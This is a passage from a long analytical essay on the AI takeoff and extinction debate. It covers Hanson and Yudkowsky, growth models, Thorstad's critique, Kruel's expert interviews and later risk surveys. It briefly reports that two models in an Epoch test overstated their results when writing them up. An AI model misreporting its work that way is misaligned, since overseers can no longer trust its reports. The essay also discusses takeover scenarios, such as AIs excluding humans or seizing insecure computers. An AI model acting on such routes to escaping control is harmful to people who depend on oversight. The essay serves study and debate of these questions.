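Hanson then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this head start in computing, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.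 Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting because Engelbart's tools had left his engineers' brains unchanged.

Hanson said much the same about minds. He argued that a mind's capability comes mainly from its content, the huge stock of knowledge and habits it has accumulated, and less from its architecture. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and had since spent his career on Cyc, a project in which people typed common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson admired Cyc. Yudkowsky considered it hopeless, and wrote that it understood even less than a chimpanzee trained to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", which would not know that Paris is the capital of France.

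Hanson also calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply it by about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over a world of billions of people. He estimated that the AI would have to be about ten billion times as capable as one person, which takes 33 doublings even if it starts at the human level. He asked what evidence there was for so many powerful discoveries in quick succession, since in AI research he had seen mostly variations on a few recycled ideas. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would need only a hundredfold to millionfold increase in power to get from its critical point to nanotechnology, which would supply the rest.

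As for trading, Hanson expected the incompatible designs of 2008 to converge, because new technologies usually begin in many forms and then settle on common standards, and because companies with customers share far more than visionaries do. If many developers used similar designs and bought content from one another, the industry could grow very fast without any one project leaving the others behind.

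The debate mattered to the extinction claim, though less than it may seem. Yudkowsky argued that even if thousands of AIs rose together, they could easily agree to cut slow, defenceless humans out of the system. Hanson answered that the AIs would keep peace among themselves through property rights and other institutions, and could not easily exterminate humans without endangering those institutions. That would give humans some protection, but only if the AIs needed the same institutions that protect people, and human elites have often kept the law's protection for themselves and denied it to everyone else.

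### Hanson's doubling times

Hanson based his view of the future on the long history of economic growth. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a short message to the Extropians list, he wrote that the world economy seemed to have gone through a series of steady growth rates, each much faster than the last. He thought another change might come within about fifty years.

The paper behind the message, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. A version revised in May 2000 compares two models. The simpler one sums separate growth curves, while the one Hanson preferred also lets an old way of growing blend gradually into a new one.

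| Way of growing | Doubling time, preferred model | Doubling time, simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 0.05 to 4 years |

In the preferred model, farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. If the next change were as large as one of those, the economy's doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of another version, Hanson wrote that the new doubling time might be "measured in days, not years".

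This forecast rests on very few cases. The preferred model also dates the full arrival of industrial growth to 2020 and gives it a doubling time that the world economy has never come near. By the same reasoning, the next transition was due in 1976 or 1996. The simpler model gives dates ranging from 1963 to 2162. To fit the data, it also requires an extra growth period with a doubling time of 58 years, a period Hanson found hard to interpret.

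Yudkowsky also questioned why Hanson's projection had the economy doubling every month whether the next great invention was a self-improving superintelligence or a series of pills that each added five points of IQ. Hanson replied that his figure was an average over everything that might come next, and that different inventions could have different effects. The reply is fair, but it also means that we can infer little from his doubling times about what would happen if the next invention were a self-improving superintelligence.

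### How returns to ability shape a takeoff

A simple equation, which neither man used, helps to show how much turned on the returns to ability. Let I stand for an AI's ability, starting at 1, and suppose that the speed at which it improves depends only on how able it already is:

dI/dt = I^a

Time is in years. The exponent a measures how much faster a more able AI improves. If a is 1, doubling the AI's ability doubles its speed of improvement. If a is 0.5, doubling its ability multiplies the speed by only about 1.4, and if a is 1.5, by about 2.8.

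| a | Ability at time t | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 4 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | infinite |

The last entry is infinite, which nothing real can be, so something left out of the equation, such as a shortage of chips or energy, must limit growth before the end of the second year. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* lists this among the objections to models of explosive growth. It is a good reason to distrust such a model near that point, but the model can still be right that growth will speed up a great deal first.

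In the equation, ability keeps growing without stalling or exploding for any a between 0 and 1, and even at 1.1 the explosion takes ten years. So it does not support the idea of a narrow keyhole. Yudkowsky could answer that real progress is not this smooth, and he did expect sudden jumps, either from an insight or from an AI seizing thousands of poorly defended computers over the internet. But then his prediction depends on those jumps as well as on the feedback.

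It is also hard to estimate *a* from the early part of a curve. When *a* is 0.9, 1 or 1.1, ability after two years is 6.2, 7.4 or 9.3, respectively. Tests of real AI systems are imperfect, so anyone using them could easily confuse the three. After ten years, ability is about 1,000 in the first case and about 22,000 in the second, and in the third it has become infinite.

The value of *a* can also change over time. Suppose it is 1.5 in the first year and then drops to 0.5 because the easy discoveries are gone. Ability reaches 4 after one year but only 6.25 after two. If *a* instead starts at 0.5 and rises to 1.5 in the second year, because the AI becomes able to do AI research by itself, ability reaches 2.25 and then 36, with the explosion only four months away. Hanson expected something like the drop, while Yudkowsky expected the rise and thought it would come by the time an AI could write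 its own textbook on AI theory, and probably well before.

### The argument about method

Hanson's deepest objection was to the way Yudkowsky reasoned. He wrote that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. Economists had spent decades testing their ideas about growth against data and one another's criticism, whereas Yudkowsky was relying on concepts of his own, such as "optimization" and "recursion", that hardly anyone else had used.

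In June Hanson had tried such a test. Yudkowsky had written that history sped up whenever a change reached the process that does the improving, and had given sex and science as examples. Hanson took this as a prediction that the largest jumps in growth should coincide with such changes. But the jump to farming was about as large as the jump to industry, Hanson argued, and writing, the kind of innovation Yudkowsky had in mind, could not plausibly have caused farming. Few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

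Yudkowsky protested that Hanson had read too much into his words and admitted that he had not thought of farming. He later added that growth in capability is hard to define. For example, a wolf that hunts better but needs more food may leave the world with fewer wolves. Hanson asked why anyone should worry that the next such change would cause an acceleration if earlier ones had no clear connection with past accelerations. The question was damaging because Yudkowsky was using history as evidence for his theory while resisting attempts to check the theory against it.

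Yudkowsky's main reply was that some events have no useful precedent. Before the first molecule copied itself, nothing in the universe's history would have led an observer to expect a squirrel. He asked how Hanson would have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that an observer then might not have had enough evidence to predict them well.

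Yudkowsky also questioned whether Hanson's own ideas were as well tested as Hanson implied. Hanson had written a paper on economic growth with machine workers, and Yudkowsky complained that the machines in it became cheaper but never thought faster than people. Hanson replied that a single quantity of labour already accounted for speed, as well as for the number of workers and their training. Yudkowsky objected that nine women cannot have a baby in one month. He was right that having a hundred times as many researchers is different from having researchers who think a hundred times as fast. Economists had little reason to study the difference, because there were no researchers that fast to hire.

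In June 2011 the two men debated in person. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a wiki page by Dai and Crowley with the same title as the book, places the event at Jane Street Capital, a New York trading firm, and says it covered the same themes as the 2008 debate. The transcript takes up about sixty pages of the book. The event did not end the disagreement, and Yudkowsky later complained of "reference class tennis", in which each person picks a favourite comparison and refuses to give it up. He wrote that Hanson treated the farming and industrial revolutions as the one true analogy.

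In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson denied that he believed in one true analogy. He regarded the three great accelerations (humans, farming and industry) as weak evidence about how often accelerations happen and how widely the gains spread. He argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the past few million years, but growth had jumped and stayed high only three times. One more factor, such as the ability of AIs to redesign themselves, was therefore unlikely to produce a fourth jump unless there was a special reason to think it would.

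That puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but by then economists had some reason of the kind he asked for. Coefficient Giving notes that in their models, growth can accelerate when the inputs to production can accumulate and yield increasing returns. Human labour accumulates slowly because people take decades to raise, while a company can copy an AI worker as soon as it has another computer. So the literature Hanson prefers gives some support to explosive growth, but much less to the idea that a single project would capture it. When the book appeared, a blogger on the economics site Econlib agreed that a superintelligence would arrive gradually and from many places, if it arrived at all. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from a 2016 book in which Hanson still described the view he opposed as one where a small team finds one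 big innovation in AI architecture.

### Thorstad's critique

In "Against the singularity hypothesis", the philosopher David Thorstad later made a more general case against the claim that AI will go on to become many times more intelligent than the cleverest human within years or months. According to Harris's summary, Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it.

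Thorstad gives several reasons for doubt. Good ideas get harder to find. Progress in AI depends on many components, and the slowest can hold up the rest. Physical and financial limits eventually constrain progress. Better hardware also improves performance less than one might hope. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. On problems such as chess, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential gains in hardware have produced only linear gains in performance.

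He also criticizes two well-known arguments on the other side. The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed that a rise in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. In the equation above, this means that a never falls below 1. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who could design a computer when other people could not, though he was not vastly more intelligent than they were. Thorstad answers that this case shows high returns at one moment, whereas the argument requires them at every stage. Bostrom had argued that a roughly constant effort doubled the power of computers every 18 months, so a growing effort from AIs would do far better. But the effort had not been constant. According to one estimate that Thorstad uses, research on chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

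That figure is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. If chips doubled in power every two years, they became about three million times more powerful over the same period, while the effort needed to keep up the pace rose 18-fold. If the researchers were programs whose output rose in proportion to the power of their chips, the supply of research would grow much faster than the difficulty, and a would be about 1.8, well inside the explosive range. Thorstad's other objections are stronger. If research ability grows only with the logarithm of computing power, or if the work has to wait for factories and slow experiments, the explosion does not follow.

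Even the finding about linear gains depends on the units. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so linear progress in ratings can mean exponential progress in those odds. Nobody knows which scale is right for measuring research ability.

Readers of Harris's summary raised other objections. One pointed out that standard growth models can produce runaway growth despite strongly diminishing returns, provided that AI can replace most labour and that economic output can buy more AI workers. A defender of the paper replied that it presented diminishing returns as only one of several reasons for doubt that a strong positive argument would have to overcome. Another reader thought the argument about bottlenecks would have wrongly predicted that machines couldn't surpass people at chess and Go. Thorstad's paper makes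 a good case against confidence in an explosion but a much weaker case that an explosion is very unlikely, and a modest probability might be enough for someone worried about extinction.

### AI research by AI in 2026

In 2008 nobody could observe an AI doing AI research. Several laboratories could by 2026, but their reports do not clearly settle whether a takeoff would be sudden.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for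 faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains.

The two statements may be compatible. If research keeps getting harder, AI could be doing much of the work while progress continues only at its old speed. The interview may also describe newer models than the October finding does. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, and because a company has little to gain from reporting that its product has not sped up its own work.

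Epoch AI, a research group, tested the more creative part of the work in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. This was a single problem, and models were improving quickly, but the result suggests that a model that can write most of a laboratory's code may still be far from coming up with its best ideas.

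More support for Yudkowsky's side comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. Ideas therefore matter a great deal, and AIs might eventually produce them. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is the sort of bottleneck Thorstad described. The gains from algorithms could also have come from many small improvements, as Hanson would expect, rather than from a few deep insights.

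So far, the feedback exists but is weak enough that a major laboratory could not detect a significant acceleration. This fits Hanson's view better, but it does not refute Yudkowsky's, because he expected human researchers to supply most of the push until AI crossed a threshold. He said in 2008 that it would count against him "to some degree" if programmers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability, using huge amounts of hardware and without the AI improving itself much. Something close to this has happened. He more firmly ruled out an AI that rises smoothly past the cleverest humans without setting off an intelligence explosion. The AIs of 2026 surpass people at some tasks and fail at others, so it is hard to say whether they have passed the cleverest humans.

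### What neither man foresaw

Both men expected AI to come either from programmers who wrote it by hand or from copies of human brains. Hanson thought the copies, which he called "ems", would probably come first. Researchers instead succeeded by training large neural networks on enormous quantities of human writing and other data. Yudkowsky had said he was "emphatically not" using neural networks, and argued that not knowing how an AI works is no advantage. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

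Each was partly right. The networks did need a vast amount of human knowledge, as Hanson insisted, but they learned it without anyone having to type it in as the staff of Cyc did, which was closer to Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky was also right that an AI good at one demanding job would tend to be good at many; by his account, Hanson had expected many specialized AIs. But the work took huge amounts of money and hardware, and it left several companies competing at the frontier, which looks more like Hanson's economy than like a small team with a secret insight. Yudkowsky has since conceded that deep learning scaled up and generalized much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson.

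As brain copying fell behind, Hanson's detailed scenario lost much of its relevance. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took up the case for a gradual takeoff in 2018, reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Hanson had given 1 per cent in 2008, but his figure was for a single AI that takes everyone by surprise.

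## Alexander Kruel's demand for evidence and his interviews with AI researchers

Most readers of LessWrong, unlike Hanson, could not argue with Yudkowsky as an equal and had no rival theory of their own. In August 2010 one of them, Alexander Kruel, a German donor to the Singularity Institute who posted as XiXiDu, asked how somebody like him was supposed to tell whether the institute was right. His post, "Should I believe what the SIAI claims?", drew more than 600 comments.

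Kruel could follow much of the reasoning on the site but could not judge how far to believe it. The estimates seemed to be supported only by one another, and he called the whole structure a castle in the air. No third party had reviewed it, yet people were giving the institute considerable sums. He accepted superhuman AI as a valid speculation and did not call the claims false, but he objected to how much the community had built on that speculation.

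Kruel also wanted to know why Yudkowsky seemed to be almost alone. Vinge, Hanson and Kurzweil all knew about the Singularity, but they were not using all their influence to warn people or giving all they had to the institute. Neither were the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler or Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Kruel reasoned that if the argument was so compelling, it should have persuaded people who knew far more than he did.

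The surviving text of Kruel's post is a revision from 6 January 2011, made after readers had begun to reply. He noted that he had made slight improvements and kept the conclusions. Many early replies discuss the science-fiction novelist Charles Stross, whose lack of alarm Kruel had evidently cited, but the revised passage on unworried experts does not mention him. Some replies that now seem to miss the point may have been answering a weaker version.

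### The replies

Yudkowsky first addressed donations, telling Kruel to discount each outcome by its probability and then give everything to the charity that would do the most expected good with the next dollar. Kruel answered that he understood the principle. If there are a hundred hungry babies and only enough food for ten, one feeds ten, but he wanted to know whether the babies were real.

Yudkowsky was blunter about the experts. He wrote that Kruel would soon learn that his clever friends and favourite novelists were "not remotely close to the rationality standards of Less Wrong". Before going further, he asked whether Kruel had read Yudkowsky's essays on quantum mechanics, which Kruel had used as an example of overconfidence. This was a poor answer to a request for outside review, because it made having read Yudkowsky's work the qualification for judging it. Another member pointed out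 that Stross was the easiest target in the post and that Peter Norvig would have been a better one. Norvig was a leading AI researcher with far more impressive credentials than Yudkowsky's, and the member recalled that he thought AGI should wait for another couple of decades of general progress.

Yudkowsky gave a better answer when a reader asked whether each step in his long argument was certain enough to make the conclusion nearly certain. He replied that his positive arguments were short, and that the long essays were meant to refute other people's mistakes. He argued that most possible artificial minds would not happen to run at human speed, and that most would not be friendly. He called such claims "antipredictions" because they sound bold only to people who start with too narrow an idea of what is likely. But the short version leaves out a forecast of which possible minds people will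 build.

Other members tried to give Kruel what he had asked for. One, who posted as gwern, offered examples of machines that already outdid people, such as the chess program Rybka, which had a rating of 3265, compared with 2851 for Garry Kasparov at his peak and about 2500 for a new grandmaster. Kruel said this was closer to evidence than anything he had seen so far in the thread, but he doubted that skill at chess revealed much about the ability to overpower humanity. Carl Shulman, who was close to the institute, conceded that there was no concise, complete and accessible statement of its case, which was a large part of Kruel's complaint.

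A member reported that David Chalmers, the philosopher whose argument Thorstad later criticized, put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at somewhat more than half and took the possible disasters seriously. Yet Chalmers had said nothing in public until the institute invited him to its conference, and he described a stigma around the subject. If other experts felt the same, their silence in 2010 was weak evidence that they had considered the argument and rejected it.

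### Jonah Sinick on credibility and openness

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who posted as multifoliaterose, argued in "Existential Risk and Public Relations" that speakers with little credibility put people off the whole subject. In a second post he took up Kruel's question and split it into two claims, first that AI was the best risk for an organisation like the institute to work on, and second that donating to the institute was the cheapest way to reduce existential risk. He thought even the first claim needed a numerical comparison with other dangers, and he knew of none that the institute had published.

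Sinick said he would accept the first claim if Yudkowsky was right that superintelligence would arrive in one to ten decades, probably towards the early end, but he saw no good reason to believe that timescale. Sixteen years later it looks considerably more plausible than he allowed, although he was right that nobody had given him a detailed case for it. In the comments he suggested asteroid defence as a rival cause, assuming a complete programme would cost at most a few hundred million dollars. Another member replied that asteroid strikes are so unlikely that beating this alternative was a very low standard.

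Sinick disliked the appeal to Yudkowsky's intelligence even more. He gave the example of Alexander Grothendieck, who was among the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century but, in Sinick's view, had badly misguided ideas about how to save the human species.

Sinick wrote that the institute's staff had not created an environment that welcomed outside criticism, and that three downvotes had just hidden one of his own comments, though three votes among thousands of readers are weak evidence of a community's attitude. His standard for openness was GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose staff answered strong criticism in public and at length. Its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, made a similar complaint about the institute in 2012. Sinick thought that unless the institute changed, donors would do better to fund a new, more accountable organisation and let the old one fold.

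He also gave the evidence on the other side. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, had written to him at length about his objections. A staff member had thanked him for both posts and promised that the institute would address them, and nobody had removed them. In February 2014 Sinick added a note to the second post saying that the institute had changed substantially and that his criticisms no longer applied.

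### Chains, routes and default outcomes

The reader who asked about the links in Yudkowsky's chain was relying on arithmetic. Suppose a conclusion needs five things to be true, and each has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it. The conclusion's probability is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. Small changes in the steps have a large effect. If each step has a probability of 0.95, the conclusion's probability is about 0.77.

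Kruel later set out the objection formally in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*. He called the case for AI risk "strongly conjunctive", meaning that many things must all be true for it to hold. His first five premises concern an intelligence explosion. Fast self-improvement must be logically possible, physically possible, economically feasible and the default result of building AGI, and people must develop AGI quickly.

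The first three premises overlap, because whatever is economically feasible is also physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is also logically possible. Someone who gives each of them a probability of 0.8 should therefore give 0.8 to all three together, not 0.51. If the remaining two are independent and also at 0.8, the total is 0.51 instead of 0.33. Kruel correctly wrote that the answer was the probability of all the premises being true at once, but he did not put in any numbers. A reader who does can easily count the same doubt three times by multiplying all five probabilities.

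By contrast, an outcome becomes more likely when several routes lead to it. If there are three independent routes to disaster, each with a probability of 0.33, the chance that none leads to disaster is 0.67 cubed, or 0.30, so the chance that at least one does is 0.70. One reader of Kruel's post had suggested that Yudkowsky might defend himself in roughly this way, by saying that his reasoning was a web and not a chain.

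Multiplying probabilities is right when every step must happen, provided each probability takes the earlier steps as given. If any one of several routes would be enough, their probabilities can be combined, but only after separating out any requirement they share. An AI might be dangerous because its builders were careless, because a military wanted a weapon, or because its values drifted as it improved itself. All three routes require an AI that is able to overpower humanity. If the probability of such an AI is 0.5, and each route has a probability of 0.33 once it exists, including the shared requirement lowers the total from 0.70 to 0.35.

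The chain can also be run in the opposite direction. Suppose that people will survive AGI only if they get five things right, each with a probability of 0.8. Their probability of survival is then 0.33. One of the institute's supporters in Kruel's thread reasoned this way about the institute itself, listing so many ways it could fail that he thought it very likely would. Any outcome looks improbable when it is described as needing many things to go right. So the underlying disagreement is about which outcome happens if nobody does anything special, and counting steps cannot resolve it.

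Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, used the same method more cautiously. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, he divides the Singularity into three steps and asks what range of probabilities a sensible person could give each.

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 100 years | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Such AI rapidly makes itself far more intelligent | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
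| This transforms the world beyond recognition | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.002 to 0.73 | 0.01 to 0.51 |

Nielsen argued that anyone whose estimate fell outside his widest range was claiming to understand more about intelligence than anybody did. He was estimating the chance of the Singularity, not of extinction, so the chance of extinction by this route would have to be lower still. A commenter objected that the answer depended on how many steps he had divided the argument into. If the last step were split in two and each half given a probability of 0.2 to 0.9, the range for that step would become 0.04 to 0.81. Nielsen replied that splitting a step cannot change its probability. That is true, but the commenter was right about the method, because people who habitually give every step a cautious middling number can make almost anything seem improbable by adding steps.

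In the same post, Kruel imagined a hundred of today's leading scientists and strategists arriving in ancient Rome with machine guns. The Romans would adapt, and the visitors would run out of ammunition, which they could not make without an industrial civilisation. The comparison shows why knowledge alone is not power, but the visitors could not have bought more ammunition in Rome, whereas an AI would arrive in a world full of factories. Shulman had already suggested that an AI could earn money online and pay people to act for it.

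Kruel also argued that an AI able to predict its own improved versions must use methods that its makers could use to predict it, and that it could not lie if they could inspect its algorithms. These arguments hold up poorly today because the builders of modern neural networks can inspect every number in them but still cannot reliably tell from those numbers what the system will do.

His remaining premises were about the institute, and here his reasoning was stronger. He supposed that unfriendly AI had a 60 per cent chance of killing everyone and that some other danger had a 10 per cent chance. Money would still do more good against the second danger if a solution to it was more than six times as likely to succeed as a solution to the first. Someone could therefore believe that the risk from AI was very high and still reasonably give to another cause.

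### Letters to the experts

During the argument in 2010, Kruel said he might write to some experts if he was not too lazy. The first to reply dismissed the institute as a cult, and Kruel later added a warning that the message reportedly contained falsehoods about Yudkowsky. From 2011 he was more systematic, emailing researchers a list of questions and publishing their answers on LessWrong. He told them that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic position and wanted to estimate how academics saw the risk.

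Kruel asked his interviewees by what year they would give a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He also asked how likely such an AI was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or less than five years, how important it was to study the risks before building one, and how likely it was to cause human extinction. AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, counts 37 interviewees in its *Kruel AI Interviews*. They included Shane Legg, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, the statistician Larry Wasserman and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Twenty people gave all three years, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070.

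Hardly any of the answers on extinction that AI Impacts reproduces support the institute. Pat Hayes gave a probability of zero and called the idea ludicrous. Tim Finin said 0.001, Brandon Rohrer less than 1 per cent and Peter Gacs near 1 per cent. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, thought it made little sense to speak of probability here. Michael Dyer, the exception, considered it certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would escape extinction only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them. AI Impacts picked these answers arbitrarily, but it judges that most of Kruel's respondents found extinction implausible.

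The sample was not representative, because Kruel chose whom to write to and the published lists contain only people who replied. Of the 27 respondents whose views on timing were detailed enough for a later dataset, AI Impacts classes ten as AGI researchers, though AGI research was then a very small field. People who choose to work on AGI are more likely than others to think that it is near and less likely to think that it will kill humanity.

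The wording of the questions also caused trouble. In an early version, Kruel asked about extinction from "badly done AI", which he defined as a self-modifying AGI that was not provably non-dangerous. The phrase ordinarily suggests carelessness, but the definition covered nearly any AGI that anyone might build, since such proofs hardly exist. Two people could therefore give very different numbers without disagreeing about anything. In the later version, Kruel dropped the phrase and asked about the next 100 years.

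Members of LessWrong had a more basic objection, which was that the respondents did not know the argument they were rejecting. One complained that the researchers seemed unaware of Omohundro's "drives" and so had no relevant context for a question about extinction. Others noticed that respondents kept answering as if Kruel had asked about the Terminator films. William Uther, one of the interviewees, said that the more likely problem resembled the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom does what he asked and will not stop. A member agreed with the comparison but thought Uther had not considered how badly that could go wrong.

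Kruel doubted that more reading would have changed the answers. He had read Omohundro's paper and was not convinced. He thought its conclusion that AI would be dangerous merely followed from its assumption that AI would push every goal to its extreme. Another member was tired of amateurs condescending to specialists who almost certainly knew more about machine learning than they did. Both sides had a point. The respondents were experts on the AI of the time, while the institute's argument was about a kind of system nobody had built. But a poll limited to people who had absorbed the institute's writings would include mostly those who liked them enough to keep reading.

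### From 37 letters to thousands of answers

Müller and Bostrom later polled many more people for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people invited answered (31 per cent). The respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI, and gave about a one-in-three chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. "Bad" covers much more than extinction, and Bostrom had a known position on the question, but the estimate was far higher than the near-zero answers that Kruel had collected.

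The best-known series of surveys began in 2016 under Katja Grace of AI Impacts. For the 2023 round, her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. One question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment. The 1,321 people asked this question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the version of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

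Critics suspected that worried researchers had been more willing to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also connected the survey with effective altruism, and reported the view that speculative dangers distract from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. Grace defended her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The response rate was 15 per cent, which she considers normal or high for a survey of this size. A larger poll of AI researchers published in 2025 had a response rate of 4 per cent. Her invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey.

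Her most persuasive check looked only at respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 per cent, so activists cannot have produced the figure. But if researchers who have barely considered the subject give the same median as everyone else, the figure may not reflect much expertise. Five per cent is also a convenient answer for anyone who means "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

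These answers also do not measure acceptance of the extinction claim, because the 2023 question was not about what would happen if builders left the safety problem unsolved. A researcher who accepted the claim but expected the builders to be careful could truthfully answer 5 per cent. Kruel's question had faults, but it addressed the claim more directly.

The answers also vary enormously with who is asked:

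| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| 59 people prominent in work on existential risk and AI safety, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a public event at Harvard | Much the same as the 2023 question, but with AI development "unimpeded" | 40–60% |

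*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the Harvard figures, which were collected before the event began. People who attend an evening discussion of AI and extinction, or who make the subject their career, are not typical.

In May 2023 many of the field's leading figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, so people could sign it whether they thought extinction was likely or a remote but serious possibility. It also has no response rate, because a petition does not record who read it and declined to sign.

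*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave some support to the old complaint that experts do not know the arguments. It found that many specialists were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21 per cent of the 111 experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the tendency that Omohundro described, and the least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. Familiarity may have made people worry, though people who were already worried may also have sought out the literature.

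By late 2026 the mood had shifted further. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that view about policy because they feared extinction, unemployment or war, and a person who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent might still find that far too high.

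This answers one of Kruel's questions from 2010. Yudkowsky is no longer almost alone, and nobody can now dismiss the danger on the grounds that people who understand AI don't believe in it. But it doesn't settle Kruel's request for evidence, because a thousand researchers who find the same argument plausible have not supplied a thousand independent pieces of evidence. Nobody has ever had feedback on a forecast of human extinction, whereas weather forecasters learn from their mistakes every day. AI researchers can say with some authority whether present methods produce systems that plan or deceive, which bears on the argument, but their training helps them much less in predicting how a superintelligence would behave. Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, and treats them as grounds for investigating further. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction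 math*, repeats Kruel's complaint for a new audience, objecting that a figure such as 10 per cent sounds scientific although no data support it.

Gowers, one of the people Kruel interviewed, has since changed his mind about how seriously to take the risk of extinction from AI. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. His main objection then was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone. In October 2026, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) described his earlier objections as the sort that occur to people when they first meet the subject and that have well-known answers. He had avoided reading about it, partly because he feared discovering that he had moral responsibilities. He has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, but says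 he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view of the risk.

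## Objections from two AGI researchers, Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore

Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore knew the argument they were rejecting, so members of LessWrong could not accuse them of not knowing it, as they could Kruel's interviewees. Both men were trying to build AGI and had argued with Yudkowsky years earlier, and they had written a paper together on why an intelligence explosion was probable. But they thought the institute was wrong to expect AGI to kill everyone. Goertzel's main complaint was that nobody had shown this to be likely. Loosemore went further and argued that the AIs in the institute's stories made no sense.

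### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

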